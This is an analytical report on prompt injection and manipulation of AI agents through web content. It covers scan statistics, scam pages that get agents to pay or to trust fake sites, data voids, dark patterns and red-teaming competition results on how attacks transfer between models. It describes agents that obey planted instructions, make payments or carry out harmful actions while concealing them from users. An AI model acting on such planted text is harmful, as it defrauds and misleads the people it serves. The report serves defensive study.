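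Where a scan looks makes an even larger difference. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, which excludes most social media. Google has observed planted instructions on social media and is saving them for a separate study. The rate seems to be much higher in job applications. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of résumés, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. Applicants know that software may read their résumés and have something to gain from fooling it, neither of which is usually true of people who own ordinary web pages.

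### From a rare page to a risk

Eight affected pages in a million would be a small risk if agents opened pages at random. If a million agents each read 100 random pages a day, together they would meet an affected page about 800 times a day. At the rates from the trials, which ranged from 1.1% for snapshots to 3.9% for plain text, they would follow the instruction between 9 and 31 times a day, and most of those instructions would ask for nonsense or object to scraping.

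But agents don't choose pages at random. For each affected page *i*, let *v*ᵢ be the number of times agents read it, *c*ᵢ the share of those readings in which the agent obeys, and *h*ᵢ the harm when it does. The expected harm is then the sum over all affected pages,

Σ *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

The scans count the pages in this sum and describe the instructions on them, which gives a rough idea of *h*. The trials estimate an average *c* for one simple task. No scan measured *v*, which can vary more than any other term in the formula. If agents read a single planted page 100,000 times in a day, that page would account for more than 100 times as many encounters as all the others in the example combined. It would have added only one page to the about 9,680 affected pages counted in the scan by Khodayari and colleagues.

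The average value of *c* is not much help for such a page either. The trials tested each combination of model, instruction and format only once, so a rate of 4% could mean that every model obeys occasionally or that a few models obey certain instructions every time. The tests on production cars and with notes beside a robot arm produced many results near 0% or 100%. If web agents behave similarly, agents running on one model might read the page 100,000 times and obey its instruction almost never or almost every time.

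The evidence on *v* is mixed. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted text among the 10,000 most popular domains, and the highest rates between rank 100,000 and rank 1 million. If agents mostly visit popular sites, they encounter planted instructions even less often than a reader choosing pages at random would. But a site's popularity with people only partly predicts what agents read. An agent searching for an obscure error message may open a page that hardly anyone has visited, and thousands of other agents with the same problem may open it too.

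The attacks on GitHub are the clearest example of how a low rate can mislead. They make up only one in 3.3 million items, but 19 of the 43 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine it named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the system first. Nineteen of the attacks (44%) tried to steal secrets, compared with fewer than one in a thousand instances on the web. GitHub agents often hold access keys, whereas an assistant that summarises an article usually has nothing worth stealing. Some of the attackers may have been researchers seeking rewards, since six attacks sent their data to services that such researchers favour.

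How long a text stays online also affects *v*. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an earlier copy, 66% already contained planted text a year before. The check covered only texts still online in October 2025, so it can't show what share of planted texts last a year. By January 2026, about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements had vanished. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place on 10 November 2026, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. Closing a bug report does not delete its text, so an agent can still read an attack long after the maintainers have dealt with it.

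Finally, an archive contains only what each site sent to the archive's crawler. A site could send planted instructions to one company's agents and a clean page to everybody else, and none of these scans would detect it. Some servers already routinely tell visitors apart. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one.

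## Pages planted to change what AI assistants say or buy

Scans that count planted pages cannot show what happens when many automated systems react to the same false report. Financial markets provided an early example in 2013, though it involved trading programs rather than AI agents, and the planted text was false news rather than an instruction.

### The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

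On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 143 points, about 1%, in two minutes. AP quickly said the report was false. The index had recovered all its losses ten minutes after the tweet, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. The US Department of Justice later attributed the tweet to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government.

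In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford put the fall in the value of the S&P 500, a broad stock index, at $136.5 billion. The drop soon reversed. Investors who sold near the bottom lost money, but mostly to those who bought from them.

Some trading programs could already read tweets in 2013, but experts disagreed about whether such programs started the fall. According to *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), Eric Hunsader, head of the market research firm Nanex, found that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and programs joined in once prices moved. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) instead reports that a program that searched trusted news sources for certain combinations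 of words set off the selling. Traders and programmers told Rogow that the program might have belonged to a fairly small firm, which regulators had not identified.

The 15-second delay is good evidence against the fastest news-reading systems, but a slower program at a small firm could have taken that long. Karppi and Crawford conclude that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult to say what caused what. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, likewise reports that nobody knows for sure.

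In either account, only a few traders or programs needed to read the tweet. Once prices began to fall, programs that had never received it could react to the fall. Hunsader estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. The hoax is therefore a better example of what Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call an interdependence cascade than of thousands of systems misreading one page. It also shows the value of a quick correction from a source everyone trusts. The US futures regulator investigated trades made just before and after the tweet and brought forward its work on risk controls for automated trading, according to Nextgov's *Commission plans response to market-moving Twitter hack* (2013).

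### Fake pages that steered agents towards payments

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that combined planted instructions with efforts to raise the attackers' pages in search results. In the first, the attackers disguised a website as documentation for a Python library and used hidden text to tell visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Human visitors also saw a request for payment. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site.

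The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text tried to make AI systems treat the fake site as the official one and recommend it to people who asked about DeBank. The text did not ask for money.

Zscaler built an agent and ran it with 26 language models in a closed test environment. For the payment scam, the agent could browse and pay, with no spending limit. For the fake DeBank site, it had to decide which addresses to trust:

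| Test | Models that failed, out of 26 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Payment scam | 4 | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fake DeBank site, with the official site for comparison | 0 | None |
| Fake DeBank site, with other pages but not the official one | 1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Fake DeBank site alone | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The payment result is the more worrying of the two because a payment is harder to undo than a wrong judgment about a website. The two Llama models date from 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash was only about half a year old. However, Zscaler made payment as easy as possible in the test because it wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. If the agent had needed its owner's approval to pay, the owner could have stopped the scam. Zscaler also does not say how often it ran each model, so a model that refused once might pay another time.

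The DeBank tests suggest that having a trustworthy page for comparison helps models a lot. Even without such a page, only one model misjudged the fake site. The summary figure of two failures in 26 combines two tests, with one failure in each.

Zscaler describes these results as showing "measurable real-world impact", but it measured the impact in its own test environment. The websites and the attempt to deceive agents were real. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the payment site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so the payments may have come from earlier scams. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, although Zscaler did not tie any loss to them.

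Amit Banker, who directs security research at the company, suspects that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Ten thousand payments of $3 would still bring in $30,000, and no single owner would lose enough to justify an investigation. Banker recommends that people approve every payment an agent makes.

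The number of agents that opened the pages is unknown. Zscaler shows the payment site at the top of search results for the fake library's name, but hardly any other page would compete for that name. It gives no figures for how the site ranked in programmers' everyday searches.

### A scam page aimed at an AI ad reviewer

An attacker can also reach many people by misleading a single AI system whose decision affects all of them. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text meant to make AI systems that check advertisements approve it. If a large advertising platform used such a system, one wrong approval could show the scam to everyone who received the advertisement.

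The page contained 24 separate attempts to plant the instruction, but Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack succeeded against an ad checker in use. It also does not show that any platform's AI reviewer read the page.

In March 2026 the company published this case with 12 others. Of the planted instructions it had detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. It rated their severity by what the author seemed to want, because it could rarely see whether they worked. The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to intentions but don't measure damage. A page that tells AI visitors to delete their database counts as "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

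The reports from Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler also overlap. Both describe a site that tried to make agents buy running shoes, and Zscaler links that site to the same GitHub account as the fake software library. The two reports are therefore not independent evidence of how many groups are attempting such scams.

### How search ranking concentrates exposure

A planted page becomes a shared cue when many agents open it, and for most pages that depends on search. An agent typically reads a few of the pages its search tool returns, so the ranking determines which of the perhaps thousands of pages on a subject inform the answers.

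Suppose 10,000 agents look up the same question in a day, 2,000 pages deal with it, and each agent reads five. If every agent chose its five pages at random, a page would have about 25 readers, and almost always between 10 and 40. If all the agents used a search engine that returned the same five results, those five pages would have 10,000 readers each and the rest would have none. The average would still be 25, but the standard deviation would rise from 5 to about 500.

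Exposure follows the same arithmetic as correlated failure. Most planted pages will have no readers, and a few will have a great many. An attacker who can raise a page in the results can get more readers than average. In the formula from the previous section, a better rank increases *v*, the number of times agents read the page, without any change to its text.

The example exaggerates the overlap somewhat. Agents word their searches differently, and search engines vary their results by place and over time. But assistants from different companies may use the same search index, so choosing a different model does not necessarily mean reading different pages. The search company can also protect every agent that relies on its results by removing the page from them.

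A new page can reach the top more easily when it has less competition. On a common medical question, it has to displace some of the many established pages, but on an obscure or invented subject there may be none. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*, and several of the best-known tests of planted claims used one.

### False claims without instructions

A web page can change what an AI system says without giving it orders. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. Futurism reports that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating his claim. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Google told the BBC that it knew people were trying to game its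 systems and was working on the problem. OpenAI said it acts against covert attempts to influence its tools.

The assistants had found a page that answered the question, and they had nothing else on the subject to compare it with. The page contained no instruction for them to reject. The test shows that one new page can quickly affect products from two companies, but an absurd claim about hot dogs is much easier to plant than a false claim about a well-known medicine.

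A later experiment supports that distinction. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools cite, and four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. The lack of competing pages may explain why the invented concept did so well. The harm is limited, however, because few people ask about an invented concept unless somebody has given them a reason to.

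Political falsehoods are a harder test because people do ask about them and their authors can publish on a large scale. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, using three prompts per story. Of the 450 responses, 33% repeated the false story, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. In 56 responses, the chatbot linked directly to a false story on one of the network's sites.

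Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published in August 2025. Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mainly when a question closely matched a story that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame these gaps in coverage, called data voids, more than a successful effort to flood the chatbots with propaganda.

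The prompts probably account for part of the gap between the two audits. Besides neutral questions, NewsGuard used prompts that assumed the false story was true and prompts that asked for an article presenting it as fact. Because these prompts put some pressure on the chatbots, NewsGuard's 33% is not the share of ordinary news questions that receive a false answer. The other audit's lower figures are probably closer to everyday use, though they come from only four chatbots and a small set of questions.

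Neither audit can show that the Pravda sites caused every repetition, because the same falsehoods circulated on social media and in Russian state media, and a chatbot could have learned them during training. The direct links are the best evidence that the sites supplied some of the answers.

The newest test gives a more favourable picture of chatbots. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse, which is a concern because people see them after an ordinary search, without choosing to consult a chatbot.

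Companies also have a commercial reason to influence assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft reported a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Microsoft found that some of these buttons also contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it later. Over 60 days it identified more than 50 different such prompts from 31 legitimate companies in 14 industries.

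The buttons contain instructions, unlike a page that is merely false. They also reach fewer people than a highly ranked page, because each user has to click. But an assistant that stores the instruction may favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many recommendations changed. It says that its own assistant, Copilot, has protections against such prompts, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour users had reported earlier.

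### Product listings and page design

If AI assistants shop for their users, a small change to a product page can affect what many customers buy. To test this, Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop for their 2025 paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and let agents choose products, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and reviews, as well as labels that marked a product as sponsored or endorsed by the shop. The randomization let them attribute changes in the agents' choices to these features rather than to product quality.

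All the models favoured products in the top row, but the column they favoured varied by model. They tended to avoid products with a sponsored label and choose those with an endorsement. In another test, a seller's AI system made small changes to a product's description, which in some cases substantially increased its market share. A seller can use these tactics without making a false statement. If a seller finds a description that makes a widely used model more likely to choose the product, it can gain sales from every customer whose agent uses that model, while human shoppers may hardly notice the change.

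Allouah and colleagues also found that the product chosen most often sometimes differed between models, and that demand could concentrate on a few products. The effect of a changed listing on a whole market therefore depends on which models customers use. Because the shop was an imitation, the results show what affects an agent's choice but not how much money real customers have lost.

Page design can steer agents as well. A *dark pattern* is a design that pushes users towards something they did not intend, such as a box for premium delivery that is already ticked. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DECEPTICON*, tested six agents on 600 tasks they had built around such designs and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites. Many involved shopping or subscriptions. The agents could always complete the task and avoid the trap. This table shows how often the design succeeded:

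| Agent's model | Built tasks | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

When Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark patterns from the built tasks, no agent took the unwanted action, and every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks. This is strong evidence that the designs caused the failures. An AI system had revised each design after seeing how an agent dealt with it, which may have made the built tasks unusually difficult. But agents took the unwanted action only slightly less often on real websites, so the revision cannot explain most of the effect.

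The abstract of *DECEPTICON* gives a success rate of over 70% for both sets of tasks. The average over the six agents is 71% for the built tasks but 66% for the real websites, which is still about twice the rate for people.

Agents and people also differed in what misled them. Claims about what other customers were doing or thought of a product steered people in 18% of tasks and agents in 60% to 94%. Hidden extras, such as an item already in the basket, worked on people 55% of the time, slightly more often than on the agent that used o3. A shop that wants to exploit agents might therefore not choose the designs that work best on people. The designs pushed all six agents in the same direction. This is the main concern for a fleet, because the agents' errors would not cancel out across customers the way random mistakes about which product to buy might.

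Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and models that reason for longer were more susceptible. Their comparison of agents does not show a simple trend, since GPT-5 did somewhat better than GPT-4o, and the agent with o3, a reasoning model, did best. That agent also used different software to operate the browser, which may have helped.

Persuasion that tries to draw an agent away from its task seems to work less often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested six models on tasks such as managing email, using copies of websites. The researchers placed instructions in the pages and worded them using persuasion techniques. On average, the agents abandoned their task in 25% of cases, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the page or the context could double the attacks' success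 rate.

GPT-5 appears in both studies, with a failure rate of 13% in one and about 70% in the other. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the large gap suggests that resistance to planted instructions does not carry over to manipulative design. A command to do something unrelated may seem suspicious, whereas a ticked box on a checkout page looks like part of the purchase. Both models in the range quoted for the persuasion benchmark and most of those in *DECEPTICON* came out in 2025, so neither study shows how well the agents of late 2026 would resist.

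## Whether what fools one model fools the others

The manipulative shopping pages misled agents built on models from three companies, but no altered road sign fooled more than one of the car models that read it. A shared cue may therefore affect a single fleet or most of the market, depending on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. Using several models is a good defence only if their weaknesses differ.

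### The monoculture argument

Two decades ago, computer security specialists had this debate about Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that nearly all computers in the hands of ordinary users ran Microsoft's operating system and so had the same flaws. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, had spread quickly because they did not have to guess much about their next target. Applied to AI models, the argument is:

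1. Many users depend on one model, or on a few models with the same weaknesses.
2. An input that exploits a weakness works on every system that has it, at little extra cost to the attacker.
3. Spare copies do not help, because they have the weakness too. They protect only against random faults.
4. Systems with different weaknesses would not all fail on the same input.

Users who all rely on one model, or on a few similar ones, risk larger simultaneous failures than users who rely on a variety of models.

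The first premise is easy to accept for copies of one model, but for models from competing companies it needs to be tested. The conclusion also leaves open how often such failures happen and what drawbacks variety has. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later criticized it on both points in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their settings, protections and networks. He also thought that one system secured by experts was safer than two run by people who knew each of them less well.

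The 2003 argument is about shocks such as worms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

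If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluators would have given it an independent opinion, which is useful even if they are less accurate. A sufficiently accurate algorithm makes up for this loss, so each firm prefers it whatever the other does. But the other firm also chooses better with the algorithm, which leaves weaker candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally adopt the algorithm, although both would hire better people on average if neither did.

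This result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it applies more naturally to trading agents that all try to buy the same cheap stock than to cars that misread the same sign. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves the question open for other models.

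### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

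Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of company. The researchers' regression for the first set estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The rate rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average and drops to about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. As models improve, switching to another company's model may therefore provide less of an alternative.

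A different brand does not guarantee a different model either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who used both for variety would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues know of no announced connection between the two models.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together, so it is not the error correlation ρ. The chance rate of one third also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but a good exam question usually has one that looks right. Mistakes in the answer key could raise the figure too, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as agreeing on a wrong one. This would affect accurate models most, since they make few real mistakes, and might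 partly explain why the figure rises with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If each firm had chosen applicants by lottery, only 0.3% would have got none. Using different models helped a great deal, even though the models were far from independent. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these exclusions were mistakes.

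Forecasting gives a more direct measure of ρ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

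That conclusion is too strong, because the measure produces high correlations even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from each forecast. Every surprise therefore counts as an error in the same direction for everyone. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two people who know nothing each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts one of about 0.083, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

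0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

Spiro takes the human range from earlier research, so the comparison is fair only if that research measured errors in the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they share a fault.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used a measure without this problem. Its agents chose between a right and a wrong answer, so the errors of two agents guessing at random would have had a correlation of zero. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an error correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were equivalent to no more than that. When the copies bet on the answers in a simulated market,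 the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy.

Between four small models from different makers, the correlation was 0.40. Ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more agents could not raise that figure above 2.5. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, did nearly as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

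Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a late stage of training that steers a model towards the kinds of answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The comparison is convincing because the models before and after the stage are otherwise the same. The figure of 1.4 is less general, because the agents answered questions from a test built around popular misconceptions instead of forecasting real events. Models may make the same mistakes more often than usual on such questions.

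### From shared mistakes to shared failures under attack

Correlated mistakes on exam questions differ from correlated failures under attack, because an attacker searches for inputs that defeat a model. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry even though only one of them obeys instructions on web pages, and two models that know quite different facts could both obey such instructions.

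Researchers would need two comparisons to link shared exam mistakes to shared failures under attack. They would first have to run the same attacks on several models and compare the number that fool two models at once with the number expected if the models failed independently. They would then have to check whether the pairs of models that share the most exam mistakes also share the most failures under attack. Researchers have made the first comparison, but nobody appears to have published the second.

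*CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, replayed attacks that people had developed against other models on two unrelated ones, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, without the defence. If the two had failed independently, about 8 attacks would have beaten both, but 62 did.

Some of this overlap comes from the mix of attacks. One broad type produced at least 90% of the successes on each model, while the types that made up most of the collection worked only about 0.4% of the time. The overlap would probably look less striking within the successful type alone. But the successful type is what matters for a fleet, and it worked on both models.

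### The 2026 prompt injection competition

The largest set of results on how attacks transfer between current types of agent comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios included agents that used online services, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could alter one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and did not reveal this in its final message to the user.

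About 3% of all attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking because the organisers hid the models' names from the participants.

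Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The results depended strongly on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
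| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on the most robust models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, describes the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

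The 44–81% range is based on only 44 attacks, so each rate has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made the attacks more transferable.

An earlier competition produced similar but less detailed evidence. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants attempted 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, again about 3%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

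### Why transfer goes mostly one way

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks are enough for weak models. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks support the idea that models share weaknesses, since between them they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

But the one-way pattern would appear even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness. Suppose that attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance. Then any attack that fools a strong model also fools a weak one, but most attacks that fool a weak model fail against a strong one. If 85 of 1,000 attacks fool the weak model and 5 fool the strong one, those 5 are among the 85. All the successful attacks on the strong model therefore transfer to the weak one, but only 5 of 85, or 6%, transfer the other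 way.

In this example, every attack that beats the strong model also beats the weak one, but the error correlation between them is only 0.23 because the weak model also fails on 80 attacks that the strong one resists. An engineer who saw only the correlation might conclude that the models fail fairly independently. For a fleet that mixes the two, the more useful number is the percentage of attacks that beat the stronger model which also beat the weaker one.

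The real results do not quite fit this picture, because the attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time rather than every time. Part of this gap is due to chance, since models do not always respond the same way twice. Some attacks failed even when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, though Claude and GPT models obeyed at least half of the repeated attacks. The transfer rate is therefore not far from what one might expect on the original target.

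An attacker who can develop attacks only on a weak model that anyone can download will probably have little success against the strongest models. Similarly, in tests on production cars, most signs prepared on research models failed. An attack that fools the strongest model is much rarer but threatens most of the market. A company that discovers one has good reason to warn its competitors, because their models are probably vulnerable too.

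### What the success rates mean

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single attempt. The participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text. They also knew which action the agent had to take, down to the details of the command. Someone writing a public web page usually knows none of this, because agents arrive with different tasks, tools and instructions. At the organisers' request, some companies had switched off the extra filters that normally protect their models.

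However, the bound leaves out attempts in which the agent did the harmful thing but told the user, because these did not count as successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. If nobody reads the final messages from a fleet's agents, the higher figure is the relevant one.

The success rates also count every failed draft. A participant who needed 200 attempts to beat a model has a success rate of 0.5%, but the text that worked may work half the time it is reused. Every agent that visits a shared web page sees the same finished text. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore estimates how hard it was to find a working attack, not what share of a fleet would follow one.

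Later tests show progress but also a wider gap between models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results from July 2026 for a benchmark made by Gray Swan. The figures, which come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
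| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The three versions of GPT 5.6 differ by a factor of more than two, so a product's maker is a poor predictor of how well the product resists attack. These figures cannot be compared with those from the competition, which counted single attempts.

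The results for GPT 5.6 Sol also show that repeated attempts are not independent. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. With 15 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases, but the measured figure is 20%. Some attacks or scenarios must therefore have succeeded repeatedly while others hardly ever did, much like the altered signs in the tests on production cars. The published rates do not show how many of the attacks beat several models.

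### When a mix of models helps

Even if two models fail on different inputs, adding the weaker one for variety can make things worse. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents shows how much depends on the second model. Take 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates in the competition, as the chances that an attack beats a strong and a weak model, and assume that each attack works on all copies of a model or on none. "Nested" means that every attack that beats the strong model also beats the weak one:

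| Fleet | Average number of agents affected per attack | Attacks that affect at least half the fleet | Attacks that affect the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the strong model | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Half strong, half weak, nested failures | 45 | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Half strong, half weak, independent failures | 45 | 9.0% | 0.04% |
| Two equally strong models, independent failures | 5 | 1.0% | 0.0025% |

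Adding the weak model multiplies the average harm by nine and, if the failures are nested, does not make a total failure less likely. With two equally strong and independent models, the average harm stays the same and a total failure becomes 200 times rarer, but there are twice as many partial failures. Schneier pointed to this drawback in 2010 when he wrote that a mixed network is vulnerable to attacks on any of its parts.

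The philosophical study *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reaches a similar condition for decisions such as hiring and lending. It concludes that several different algorithms use information better than a single one, provided that the single algorithm is only as good as each of the others. Companies using AI agents could not easily meet that condition in July 2026. The four most robust models in the table of later results were all Anthropic's, and the best model from another maker was eight times as likely as Opus 5 to fail within 15 attempts. A company that wanted a second supplier therefore had to accept much weaker protection for part of its fleet.

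Equally good models may fail on the same inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied when several simple classifiers trained on the same data can avoid failing together. Another training run may produce a classifier without a mistake that arose by chance during training, but more runs cannot help if the data lack the necessary examples.

Suppose a type of road sign appears in one street picture in 10,000. A random collection of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of not including the sign, in which case every model that uses the collection will be trained without an example of it. With 50,000 pictures, the chance drops below 1%. Large language models are far more complicated, but their makers all train them on large parts of the same public internet. Spiro suggests this is one reason the models make similar errors.

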